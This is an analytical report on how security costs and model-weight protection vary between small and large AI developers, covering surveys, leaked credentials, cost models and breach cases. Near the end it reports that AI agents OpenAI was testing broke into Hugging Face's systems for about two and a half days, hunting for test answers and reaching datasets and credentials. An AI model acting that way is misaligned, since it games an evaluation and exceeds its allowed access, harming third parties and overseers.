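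The IANS staffing figures are consistent with this. Among security chiefs with fewer than ten people on their team, 72% said the team was somewhat or significantly understaffed, and 6% said it had enough people. Among those with teams of 100 or more, 19% said the team was understaffed and 22% said it had enough people. Small teams have to cover the same basic functions without enough people to assign a specialist to each.

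These are opinions from managers who have a reason to say they need more staff. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) covers 355 security chiefs at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and they also described a job that was growing faster than its resources. The larger problem is that a survey of security chiefs can't include companies that don't have one. The least protected small firms are probably missing from the sample, so the true gap between large and small companies could be wider.

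### Leaked credentials at leading AI companies

Wiz, a cloud security software company, searched for leaked credentials at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. Credentials here are keys or tokens that let a program log in to a service. Engineers sometimes leave them in code they publish on GitHub, a site for sharing software. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the listed companies with a presence on GitHub had leaked at least one verified credential. SecureWorld's article on the study, *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (November 2025), identifies the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy.

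They searched more thoroughly than an ordinary scan does, using methods that a patient thief could also have used. They read old versions of code, deleted copies and activity logs as well as current files. They also used membership lists, followers and code contributions to identify people who seemed to work for each company, and searched those people's personal accounts. They looked for the kinds of keys that AI services issue, which many scanners don't recognise.

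Some of the leaks gave direct access to models and data. At one company, which did not give permission to be named, a token in a deleted copy of some code gave access to about 1,000 private models. Several employees at the same company also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, and these exposed the training data for many private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either did not reach the company or got no reply. Setting up an address for security reports costs almost nothing, so a small budget does little to excuse these failures.

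The 65% figure has several weaknesses as evidence about smaller developers. Wiz sells security products and benefits from alarming results. Its list includes Anthropic alongside companies such as Glean, which sells search software to businesses, and Crusoe, which runs data centres, so many of the firms are either not small or not mainly model developers. The list leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google, so there is no comparison group, and Wiz didn't break the result down by company size. The list also isn't a random sample of AI companies, and even a random sample of fifty would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

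Counting companies with at least one leak also makes large firms look worse. If every employee at every firm had a 1% chance of leaking a working key, a firm of 40 people would have a 33% chance of at least one leak, and a firm of 400 would have a 98% chance. Leaks per employee would be a fairer measure. It would also help to know what each key could open, because Wiz's total counts a key to a minor testing account the same as the token for 1,000 models.

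The smallest GitHub presence among the companies with leaks in Wiz's report was 14 members and no public repositories. The largest among those without a leak was 28 members and 60 public repositories. Wiz thinks the second company probably managed its credentials well, and concludes that leaks are preventable. Two companies can't establish a pattern, but a firm with 28 members on GitHub did avoid the leaks that most companies on the list had.

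Scans for AI computing clusters that anyone can reach over the internet could provide another kind of evidence. An open cluster may hold weights and data that a developer is currently using. But a scan finds a network address, which often belongs to a cloud company and doesn't identify the customer renting the cluster. There seems to be no reliable count of how many exposed clusters belong to smaller developers, or how many contain anything worth stealing.

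### Published commitments and outside ratings

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. The signatories included Mistral, Cohere and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as well as the largest laboratories.

A published framework is better evidence of a developer's intentions than of its actions, since the developer usually writes the document and judges its own compliance. It can also be hard to tell which asset a security document covers. For example, Cohere's account of how it hides customers' prompts reveals little about who inside the company can copy its weights.

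Outside ratings at least use the same questions for every developer. An independent panel graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas.

| Developer | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ |
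| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

Mistral, the clearest example of a smaller developer on the list, came last. But money doesn't explain the order very well. Alibaba is an enormous company, but its cloud business scored almost the same as Z.ai. Anthropic ranked above Google and Meta, which both have far more staff.

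None of the six areas covers security alone, so Mistral's F does not measure how well it guards its weights. It would also make little sense to lower Mistral's grade for not protecting models whose weights it publishes. The grades may partly reflect how much each developer writes about its practices, which is easier for a company that can pay people to write policy documents.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes a new indicator for whether developers disclose what they do to prevent the theft of their models. The indicator measures openness, so a developer could earn the credit by honestly describing weak protection, while one with excellent security might miss it by withholding details to avoid helping attackers.

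### What the largest laboratories did in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and began a company-wide effort to catch up. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

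The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the 150 engineers were about 3% of its staff. The share was probably somewhat higher in April, when the company was presumably smaller. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year and the work took three months, the effort cost roughly $15 million, or half of Alder's annual revenue. Alder has only 80 employees, so it couldn't copy the effort even if it had the money.

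But Alder wouldn't need 150 engineers. Part of Anthropic's work was to retire old infrastructure and services that many teams shared, and a younger, smaller firm has less to retire. Anthropic also gave fewer people and programs permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A developer with one cluster might make both of these changes in a few weeks if it had someone who knew how.

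The figure of 150 leaves out Anthropic's permanent security team and includes people who worked on reliability and privacy, so it doesn't measure the company's security staff either.

In August, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person quoted in a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. This can't be compared with Anthropic's effort without knowing how many production engineers OpenAI has. OpenAI also said in November that it would pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional report of a flaw in its systems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). A payment of that size would use 83% of Alder's annual security budget if Alder spent the average share of revenue on security.

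These efforts followed years of internal complaints. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared collection, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. Three people said the company had not regularly checked its internal tools for security problems. Will DePue, a former researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

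*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes a more recent case in which two employees emailed executives to warn about poor monitoring and security during tests of new models. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, now reviews its internal tools regularly, and does not keep its model weights with its shared code. The last point matters because much of the criticism concerns code and research notes, and a company can be careless with those while still guarding its weights well. Most of the critics are also anonymous, and people who are satisfied with a company's security rarely contact reporters. But outside researchers told Reuters that they got into the shared code in July, so at least some of the complaints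 have a basis.

AI security specialists disagree about what level of protection the leading companies have reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly RAND's SL3. Gekker and colleagues estimated that laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year, which implies that they hadn't reached it yet. Neither judgement comes from a published audit. A single level may also be too crude, since the essay notes that Anthropic already allows only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. There seems to be no comparable estimate for smaller developers.

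### Whether size predicts protection

A large developer can do more about security once it decides to act. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its filing. Alder, by contrast, might have to release its next model on time to pay for its computers.

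It is unclear whether large developers are better protected than small ones. They have more to spend, but they also have more employees who might make a mistake or take a bribe, more code, and more determined attackers. If a firm of forty people keeps its weights on one server that only two engineers can access, it may be safer from a dishonest employee than a company of 5,000 with dozens of systems that handle weights. It would probably be less safe from a state hacking team, because nobody would be monitoring the server overnight.

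The scarcity of news reports about security lapses at smaller developers is weak evidence that they are secure. Reporters and security researchers look much harder at OpenAI than at a firm like Alder, and a company with thousands of employees has more people who might complain. A small developer may also lack the monitoring to notice a theft.

Statistics on cyberattacks in general have a similar problem. At least one in five incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Verizon data in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. Calculating the risk per company from that share requires knowing how many companies of each size there are. Small companies vastly outnumber large ones, so the average small company may well suffer fewer detected incidents than the average large one. The figure also doesn't measure how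 well the attacked companies had protected themselves.

Cheaper AI tools may reduce the advantage of having a large security team. OpenAI uses AI to sort almost all of its security alerts before a human analyst sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that most companies could start looking for bugs in their systems with existing, lower-cost models. A small firm could use such a model to check its code for leaked keys every night, though someone would still have to replace the keys. Axios also quotes a PwC adviser saying that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered attacks.

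On this evidence, a developer's size predicts fairly well how much money and staff it can put into security, but doesn't reliably indicate whether its weights are safe. How a firm stores its weights and how many people can copy them may matter more than its revenue, but this information isn't public for most developers, large or small.

### What developers would have to disclose

South Korea requires some companies to publish how much they invest in information security and how many people work on it. The requirement applies to listed companies with revenue of at least 300 billion won (roughly $200 million), among others. A planned change would extend it to all listed companies from 2027, according to Samil PwC's *AI 기반 정보보호공시 지원 서비스* (2026), a brochure for the accounting firm's disclosure service. The brochure also reports that 52.5% of the disclosures in a sample check needed correction,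 so unaudited figures may be unreliable.

The change could produce some of the first official security figures for a smaller model developer. Upstage, a Seoul start-up that trains its own models, planned to list in South Korea by the first half of 2027 at the latest, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Upstage Hires KB Securities, Mirae for Korea IPO* (2025). If it lists, it would presumably have to report such figures, but they might be hard to interpret. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage, Preparing for IPO with Daum and Timely* (2026) reports that Upstage has bought the operator of Daum, a large web portal. A total for the whole group would combine the costs of protecting the models and the portal.

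To show how spending and protection vary with size, developers would need to disclose at least:

- yearly security spending, alongside revenue and computing costs
- the number of people who work on security, including contractors and part-time staff
- how many people and programs can copy the weights, and how many outside companies hold the training data
- the result of an outside test against a fixed standard

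A firm could report the first three in broad ranges, such as "one to three security staff", to avoid giving attackers a detailed picture. An industry body could also publish averages for small and large developers without naming any of them.

Counting breaches would take too long to show whether small developers lose weights or data more often than large ones. If 5% of large developers and 10% of small ones did so each year, a one-year study would need about 430 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are far fewer large AI developers than that, so the study would have to run much longer.

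A standard test would need far fewer firms. An outside team could get two weeks and a fixed budget to try to copy a dummy file stored the same way as the real weights. If the team succeeded at 90% of small developers and 30% of large ones, a study with about a dozen firms in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the same firms again after they increased their security budgets would also give some idea of how much protection the extra money had bought.

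## How fixed costs of security weigh on a small firm

Fixed security costs take a larger share of a small firm's money, and they can be high enough that the firm gives up on serious security. For example, Alder, the smallest of the three invented developers, needs someone to watch its servers overnight, as does Cedar, which has more than 160 times Alder's revenue.

### Which costs grow with the firm

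The table sorts the main security measures by what makes them more expensive.

| Measure | Type | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| First security hires | Fixed | Very little, until they have more work than they can do |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Mostly fixed | More alerts to investigate |
| Outside audit | Mixed | More systems and buildings to inspect |
| Hardware login keys | Variable | Each new employee |
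| Staff vetting | Mostly variable | Each person with access, and how often the firm repeats the check |
| Secured building | Mostly fixed | Floor space and number of sites |
| Slower research | Mostly variable | Each researcher who has to wait |

Hourly rates from defense contracting give a rough idea of the staff costs. To estimate what its contractors would pay for security certification, the US Department of Defense assumed that a senior staff IT specialist costs about $117 an hour including benefits (Federal Register, 2024). At that rate, one full-time hire would cost around $243,000 a year. An engineer who knows how to protect AI clusters would probably cost more.

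Staffing one monitoring desk around the clock for a year, at the department's rate of about $82 an hour for a less senior specialist, would cost about $718,000. That is 2.4% of Alder's revenue and 0.014% of Cedar's. If Alder spends the average share of revenue on security, the desk would cost more than three times its whole security budget. A commercial monitoring service would probably charge Alder less, because one analyst can watch several customers' systems.

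Audits cost somewhat less for small firms. The department expects a team of three assessors to spend 120 hours in total certifying a small contractor, and a team of five to spend 200 hours on a larger one. At $260 an hour, the assessors' fees come to about $31,000 and $52,000.

The work of vetting staff grows with headcount, and firms have to repeat it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for new checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on how sensitive a person's role is. With 80 employees, Alder would have to run 53 to 74 checks a year.

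Slower research may be one of the largest costs of security, although the firm is never billed for it. Suppose a small firm has 30 researchers who each cost $400,000 a year, and new approval rules take up 5% of their time. The firm then loses $600,000 of work a year, many times what it would pay security assessors. The loss per researcher can also be larger at a small firm. If two people must approve any use of the weights and only three employees are qualified, work that uses the weights stops on any day when two of them are unavailable.

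### A fixed cost in the Gordon-Loeb example

In the earlier example, the developer with $20 million to lose spent $1.83 million on security, with no fixed cost, and came out about $3.34 million ahead. Now suppose it must first pay $4 million for a basic team, monitoring and an audit, and the rest of its spending does nothing without them. The fixed cost exceeds the $3.34 million gain, so investing would leave the developer about $660,000 worse off than doing nothing. It therefore spends nothing, and its chance of a breach stays at 40%.

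The same $4 million fixed cost is a small burden for a developer that stands to lose $2 billion. Such a developer pays it and still spends about $27 million more on security.

| Developer | Fixed cost | Other security spending | Chance of breach | Net gain from security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands to lose $20 million, no fixed cost | $0 | $1.83 million | 14% | $3.34 million |
| Stands to lose $20 million, pays the full fixed cost | $4 million | $1.83 million | 14% | −$0.66 million |
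| Stands to lose $20 million, does nothing | $0 | $0 | 40% | $0 |
| Stands to lose $20 million, splits the fixed cost with a similar firm | $2 million | $1.83 million | 14% | $1.34 million |
| Stands to lose $2 billion, pays the full fixed cost | $4 million | $27.3 million | 1.4% | $740 million |

With the formula used earlier, the gain before any fixed cost is

(√(avL) − 1)²/a,

and the developer should invest only if this is more than the fixed cost. With a 40% vulnerability and a fixed cost of $4 million, the break-even point is a potential loss of $22.5 million. A developer just below that point spends nothing. One just above it spends about $6 million, including the fixed cost, and has a 13% chance of a breach. Without a fixed cost, two firms this similar would have almost the same budget.

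If two small firms split the fixed cost equally, investing is worthwhile for both. A developer with only $10 million to lose would gain $1 million before the fixed cost, so at least five such firms would have to share it. These arrangements are also fragile, because if one of two partners leaves, the other must cover the full $4 million and should stop investing too.

In the earlier example, outsiders' expected loss falls from $32 million to $11.3 million if the small developer invests the amount that is best for itself. A conditional grant of $700,000 would be enough to make it invest, and would reduce outsiders' expected loss by more than $20 million. A subsidy can therefore be unusually good value when a firm is just short of the point where security pays for itself. But a funder would struggle to identify such firms, since every applicant has a reason to claim it is one of them.

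A developer can take cheaper steps before spending the $4 million, which the example treats as an all-or-nothing purchase. Suppose that spending $100,000 to require a second proof of identity, close old accounts and keep weights off laptops lowers the chance of a breach from 40% to 25%. The developer should do this immediately, because it cuts the expected loss by $3 million.

Taking the cheap steps also makes the expensive ones less worthwhile. Once the chance of a breach is down to 25%, further security is worth only about $1.53 million to the developer before the fixed cost. Two firms splitting the $4 million fixed cost would now both lose money, so at least three would have to share it. A small developer could reasonably take only the cheap steps and accept a 25% chance of losing its model.

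The model also charges the whole $4 million to a single year. That is about right for salaries, but a locked server room lasts for many years, so its cost should be spread over them. The model also does not include whether the developer can raise the cash.

### What American defence contractors pay

Real costs are less fixed than the $4 million in the example. The Department of Defense requires many of its contractors to meet the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, Level 2 has 110, and Level 3 adds 24 that are stricter. The contract rule of September 2025 affects more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*.

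The department estimated costs separately for small and larger contractors:

| Cost | Small contractor | Larger contractor | Small as a share of larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-check, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 | 148% |
| Level 2 self-check, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 | 76% |
| Level 2 outside certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 | 89% |
| Level 3 set-up | $2.7 million | $21.1 million | 13% |
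| Level 3 upkeep, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million | 12% |

The Level 1 check costs the small contractor more because the department assumes it hires an outside provider at $260 an hour, while the larger contractor uses its own IT specialist at $97. Preparing for the Level 2 assessment and taking part in it also cost the small contractor more, by about $11,000, although it pays the assessors about $21,000 less.

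Certification at Level 2 is therefore close to a fixed cost. If Alder paid the small contractor's price and Cedar paid the larger contractor's, Alder would spend 0.12% of its revenue each year, about 150 times Cedar's share of 0.0008%. But the $35,000 a year that Alder would pay is hardly enough to drive it out of business.

At Level 3, by contrast, the larger contractor pays about eight times as much as the small one, mainly because the department expects small firms to have simpler systems. The cost would still take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. Including upkeep, the engineering would cost a small contractor about $1.39 million a year over the first three years, or 4.6% of Alder's revenue. Cedar would spend about 0.2% of its revenue at the larger contractor's price.

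If $1.39 million a year replaced the $4 million fixed cost, the hypothetical developer with $20 million to lose would come out about $1.95 million ahead by investing. A developer with less than about $12 million to lose would still do better to spend nothing. On these figures, the fixed cost is a serious obstacle for firms with secrets of modest value, but not for every small firm.

For its Level 3 figures, however, the department assumed that the contractor already met Level 2. It left the cost of meeting Level 2 out of its estimates, reasoning that earlier rules already required contractors to put the Level 1 measures in place by 2016 and the Level 2 measures by 2017. The Level 2 figures therefore cover only the cost of proving that a firm is secure, and the department assumed that the firm would pass on its first attempt.

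A consultancy's white paper, *Impact of CMMC options for DIB contractors*, estimates that preparing for CMMC Level 2 and implementing the measures costs from $40,000 to more than $250,000. At the top of that range, this work costs more than twice as much as the certification.

These estimates apply only partly to AI. Level 2 protects sensitive but unclassified information, much of which resembles the documents and records in a private training dataset, but it was not designed for clusters of AI chips. A contractor can limit an assessment to the systems that handle the protected information. A developer could similarly limit the systems that handle weights by keeping them on a few machines, but this would be much harder for training data that passes through labelling firms and several cloud accounts.

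### Cloud certification and privacy law

FedRAMP's approval process for cloud services is a closer match for AI developers that sell access to a model over the internet. *Cloud Security*, a January 2024 report from GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected estimates of the cost of seeking approval from eight cloud providers, three of them small businesses. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

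This range is a poor guide to how costs vary with firm size because the firms counted different things. One counted only its outside assessor and reported about $367,000. A small business that counted its assessor, staff, contractors and system upgrades reported $3 million, which would be a tenth of Alder's annual revenue. Four of the eight left out staff and contractors. The $3 million figure is probably a better guide to what a small firm has to spend in total, but it comes from a single company. FedRAMP is meant to protect government data, so a developer could win approval without securing its training cluster.

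Certification may be getting cheaper. FedRAMP (2025) reports that by September 2025 it had cut the final review on its traditional route to under 30 days, which helps a small firm that has to pay staff while it waits for its first government customer. It has also tested a new route, 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. According to FedRAMP, the first pilot initially led to 12 approvals from 26 submissions for low-risk services, and the second led to 8 from 14 for moderate-risk services.

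Being small can even help on the automated route. When FedRAMP (2025) announced participants in the second pilot, it praised Meridian LMS, a software provider whose relatively small compliance team and simple product let it move very fast. Alder might also benefit if it has one model and one cluster, since its engineers would have fewer systems to connect to the automated checks.

Small providers could also inherit basic security controls from the large clouds they build on. FSCAC, a federal advisory committee on cloud security, drafted a proposal for approved packages of such controls. Assessors would then check only what was unique to the small provider's service. An AI developer that rents its machines could then share part of the cost of its audit as well.

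Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 2018, provides evidence from a much larger group of firms. This privacy law applies to firms of any size and requires them to secure personal data, keep records and delete data on request. Surveys put the typical cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones, according to ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*. The economist Jiménez Hernández describes these sums as a mixture of fixed and variable costs. If they applied to the invented developers, Alder would pay 5.7% of a year's revenue and Cedar 1.4%.

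Studies of profits support this, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Frey and Presidente compared firms with different exposure to European markets before and after 2018. They found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% while sales did not fall, which suggests that the damage came from higher costs rather than lost customers. Earlier results from the same research suggested that small firms suffered most. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* says that the main burden fell on companies with fewer than 500 employees. Tech Monitor reported that profits fell by about 12% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones.

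Both earlier figures are more than twice the later average of 2.1%, so the estimates fell considerably between versions. The gap between small and large firms may have shrunk too, so it would be unwise to rely on the 12% figure.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, found that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, had the same effect on firms as a 22% rise in the cost of data. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because firms spent little on data compared with computing. AI developers also spend heavily on computing, so the effect on their total costs might be small too. But they depend on data more than most firms do. European firms responded to the law by storing 26% less data than comparable American firms, and an AI developer that did the same could end up with a worse model.

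Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, concluded that most studies of GDPR, though not all, found that it harmed firms. He also warned that researchers struggle to find a suitable comparison group because the law affected so many companies at once. GDPR is better evidence of how a broad rule affects small firms than of the cost of protecting weights, since much of the cost of compliance comes from duties such as answering deletion requests.

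### Costs at SL5 that a firm cannot buy in part

At the highest security level, more of the cost comes in large pieces. Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026) is meant to cover the measures that developers have to plan years in advance. It contains no prices, but its requirements show which costs a small firm could not scale down.

The most sensitive systems would run on a network with no outside connection. People could use that network only from inside a specially built room whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The room would have no windows unless safety codes required them. Shielding would block the radio signals that computers give off, because a skilled attacker can extract information from them. People would enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. The shielding works only if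 it is complete, so a firm with one rack of servers needs almost everything that a firm with twenty racks does.

The staffing rules are also hard to scale down. Two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present whenever anyone was in the room and escort everyone else. If the room were in use around the clock, this would take 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees, which is 11% of Alder's staff. Cedar would also need at least nine for a room of its own.

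Some requirements do cost less for a small firm. Traffic between buildings has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, but a firm with only one building needs neither. The most sensitive racks need their own shielding, so a firm with fewer racks pays less. The draft also calls for software to screen all incoming data for content meant to sabotage a model, and for people to review what it flags, which costs less when there is less data.

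The hardest requirement for a small firm to meet is influence over chip design. The draft calls for AI chips that can block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the data passing between them and resist physical tampering. Current commercial chips do not fully meet these requirements. Manufacturers have to build in such features before they finalise the design, so a developer has to negotiate for them years before it can buy the chips. Nvidia has much less reason to listen to Alder than to a customer that buys hundreds of thousands of chips.

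But Alder does not need to win that negotiation itself. Once a manufacturer adds a feature for its largest customers, smaller ones can buy or rent the same chip and avoid nearly all of the design cost. The smaller customers cannot choose the features or when they are released, and a feature designed for a huge data centre may not suit them. Alder cannot share the cost of a shielded room in this way unless it rents space in one.

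Few small developers need SL5 today. The draft is mainly intended for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and the group behind it wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its requirements would matter to a smaller developer if it built a model of similar value, or if a government extended them to every developer above a capability threshold.

### Cheap measures and AI tools

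Many of the first security measures a small firm needs are inexpensive. The Department of Defense estimates that a small contractor can check itself against the 15 basic Level 1 requirements with about 28 hours of work a year. RAND's SL1 and SL2 rely largely on similar precautions. The cost of a monitoring desk doesn't explain why a firm has not taken these steps. However, they do much less to stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee.

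AI tools could reduce some of the larger costs, as the founders of Town and Modal found with monitoring and outside consultants. Other founders told Newcomer they were also impressed, though none gave figures. If software sorts the overnight alerts and wakes an engineer only for the serious ones, Alder could put a few people on call instead of paying $718,000 a year for a staffed desk.

A fairly small saving could determine whether a firm near the break-even point invests in security. The hypothetical developer would not pay a fixed cost of $4 million but would pay anything below $3.34 million, so it would invest if a tool cut the cost by a sixth.

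The savings may not always last. One founder told Newcomer that many of the flaws these tools find are in older systems, so part of the benefit could be a one-time clean-up. The tools are cheaper to use for a young developer with little old code to clean up, but also less valuable. Monitoring differs from a clean-up because a firm needs it every night.

Attackers can use the same models. Modal's co-founder, Erik Bernhardsson, said that where a system has a vulnerability, "you can now hack something in a few hours." Suppose this raises the invented developer's chance of a breach from 40% to 50%. It should now pay the full $4 million, because doing nothing has become even more expensive. Its total expected cost, including security, rises from $8 million to about $9.3 million. Small firms would also spend more if attacks had become more dangerous, so higher spending doesn't prove that security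 has become cheaper for them.

AI tools help mostly with work that people do at a screen, such as reading logs and checking code. They don't make a shielded room cheaper, and they can't serve as the second person when two people must be present in it.

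## What is lost when a smaller developer is breached

The results of the Gordon-Loeb examples depended heavily on an invented figure, the $20 million a developer would lose in a theft. Little public data exists on how much breaches have cost AI companies, but there is more information about what thieves took, who noticed, and what the company did next.

### Two leaks of model weights

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating images, lost its image model in October 2022. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. In a takedown notice that GitHub (2022) published the following month, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, asked the site to remove one repository and more than 20 copies of it. The repository linked to downloads of the leaked software and contained some of the code that ran NovelAI's service. Anlatan wrote that it had caught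 the same user once before "distributing our model and development code." A post by a Hugging Face user, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes another notice from Anlatan about "leaked checkpoint" files, which contain saved weights.

The notices could remove copies from websites but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them. Anlatan survived and kept training models. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer image model, which it calls state of the art. An anonymous user guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, dates that model's release to November 2023 and identifies the leaked one as V1. The company later published the V1 anime weights itself, apparently in August 2024, according to the file history of NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*. If the guide is right, Anlatan gave away some version of the stolen model less than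 two years after the theft. The model probably had little commercial value by then, perhaps partly because of the leak. We can't know how much money the theft cost without figures on lost subscribers.

In January 2024, a Mistral model known as "miqu" leaked through a customer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a company with early access, according to VentureBeat. The employee released a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Users found the files on Hugging Face and the message board 4chan and guessed where they came from before Mensch confirmed it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps an owner recognise its model but doesn't prevent anyone from running it.

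Mensch left a comment suggesting that the person who posted the files "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove them. The Decoder reported that the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly released model, in most early community tests. Mistral still grew quickly. In March 2025 Mensch told Fortune (2025) that revenue had risen 25-fold in a year, and the staff had grown from a few dozen to 200. He did not give the revenue figure, and Mistral might have grown faster without the leak. But losing an older model did not ruin the company, which was already training better ones.

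### Whether the two leaks count as theft

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reportedly says that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI case, since Anlatan publicly complained about copies of its stolen model.

Scope probably explains the difference. Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and focus on risks at the frontier of capability. A model that draws anime is neither general-purpose nor at that frontier. Mistral's model was general-purpose, but the customer had Mistral's permission to have a copy, so one could call its release a leak rather than a theft.

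A lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none have happened. The public learned about the NovelAI and Mistral leaks because people shared the files openly, whereas a spy agency or a rival developer would keep its copy secret.

### Breaches that exposed data and credentials

In January 2025 Wiz, the company that scanned for leaked credentials, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem. It is unclear whether anyone else had copied the records by then.

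A hacker who broke into Suno, which makes a music generator, took code describing how the company collected its training data. According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, the hacker also reportedly obtained information about hundreds of thousands of customers, including email addresses and phone numbers. Suno confirmed the hack to the news site 404 Media and said it had trained its models on publicly available music.

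Small firms sometimes learn about a breach from their customers. *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022* describes how someone changed the pictures on the home page of AI Dungeon, a text game that runs on language models. Several players messaged the team about it before any alert did. The team then fixed the weakness and replaced all its system credentials in less than half an hour. An attacker who quietly copied files, rather than making changes for people to see, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

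Hugging Face detected a breach of its systems in July 2026, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alerts, flagged a pattern of suspicious activity. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. According to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, they were looking for the answers to a test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face identified five affected customer datasets, but the agents also reached other systems.

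Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered public models or its software packages. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the breach to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which left them with some of the work. Much of the breach took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

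A similar clean-up could be a serious expense for Alder. If ten engineers who each cost $400,000 a year spent four weeks on it, Alder would lose about $308,000 of their time. That is roughly one and a half times its yearly security budget, if it budgets the average share of revenue.

According to AsiaOne, OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to OpenAI's models for defence. Alder might not get similar help. OpenAI had an obvious reason to help Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents had caused the breach.

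One of Hugging Face's engineers said that the agents ran destructive commands to its cloud systems only as simulations. The damage in this case was limited, but a criminal with the same access could have done far more.

### The case that stolen weights add little

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. Someone who steals a general-purpose model therefore gets, at most, a few months' use of something better than what anyone can download. Many smaller developers are behind the frontier, which shortens that advantage further, and a model six months behind the best is probably already worse than a free one.

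This also limits how much the developer can lose. Suppose it earns $1.5 million a month from customers who would leave if they could get an equally good model free, and a thief publishes the developer's weights today. It can lose at most the income it would have earned before a legitimate free model caught up. The figures below are invented, apart from Epoch's four-month lag.

| Stolen model | Months until a free model catches up | Most income the developer could lose |
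|---|---|---|
| General model, six months behind the best | 0 | $0 |
| General model, two months behind the best | 2 | $3 million |
| General model, level with the best | 4 | $6 million |
| Specialised model with no close free rival | 18 | $27 million |

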